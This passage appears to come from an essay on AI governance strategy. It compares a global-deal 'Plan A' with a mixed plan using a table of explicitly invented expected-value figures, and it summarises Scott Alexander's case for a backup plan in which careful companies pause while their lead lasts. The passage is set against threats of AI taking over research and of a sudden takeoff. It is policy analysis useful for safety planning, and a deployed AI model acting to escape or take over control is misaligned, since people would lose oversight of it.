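It does badly on reversibility because nobody can make published research secret again. If the deal collapsed after dozens of companies had caught up, the world might have a faster and more crowded race than before. With its current dates, the plan also fails one half of Mowshowitz's test. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected an AI able to take over AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, two years before the deal in the story. The authors say they want something like Plan A soon because they don't know how much time remains, and that they used the 2029 date only to make the story concrete.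 But an earlier deal would have to work without much of the verification technology.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal scores 80 at any natural takeoff speed if it holds and 5 if it collapses. The table gives the chance of success Plan A needs to match the mixed plan's expected score. The last column assumes a good backup plan, which raises the score after a collapse to 20.

| Chance of sudden takeoff without a deal | Expected score of mixed plan | Success needed | Success needed with a backup |
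|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 75% | 68% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 57% | 46% |
| 80% | 34 | 39% | 23% |

Plan A is easier to justify the more likely a sudden takeoff is. Someone who thinks a sudden takeoff is 80% likely could support Plan A even if she thought it would probably fail. If she put the chance at 20%, she would need to be confident that the deal would hold. A planner who insists on at least 20 points in a sudden takeoff would reject Plan A without a backup, however good its odds, but accept it with one.

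Scott Alexander, the writer of Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar case for a backup in *Against SURA* (2026). He uses "Plan A" more broadly, for any attempt to get a global pause that would ideally last decades. His backup, Plan C, is for a world where the race continues. The companies that take alignment seriously would coordinate a pause for as long as their joint lead over the others allowed, use it for safety research on very advanced systems, and release a superintelligence they hoped was safe just before a careless rival caught up. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better for that situation.

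Alexander thinks people should work as hard as they can for a global pause while staying ready to carry out the backup competently. He objects to a view he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), which would have careful companies stop regardless of what their rivals do. He thinks this gives up much of the backup for little or no extra chance of a global pause. His critics could reply that a company that makes a real sacrifice by stopping sends a stronger signal than one that keeps building and promises to pause later.

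The two plans also need different preparations. A global pause needs informed politicians, public support and verification technology. The backup needs careful companies to be ahead and to have good safety teams, so some people who fear the race must take part in it. Auditors, strong security and a rehearsed halt would help with both plans. A planner who wanted to rely on a treaty could fund these first, with little harm to the treaty effort, and would still have them if negotiations failed.
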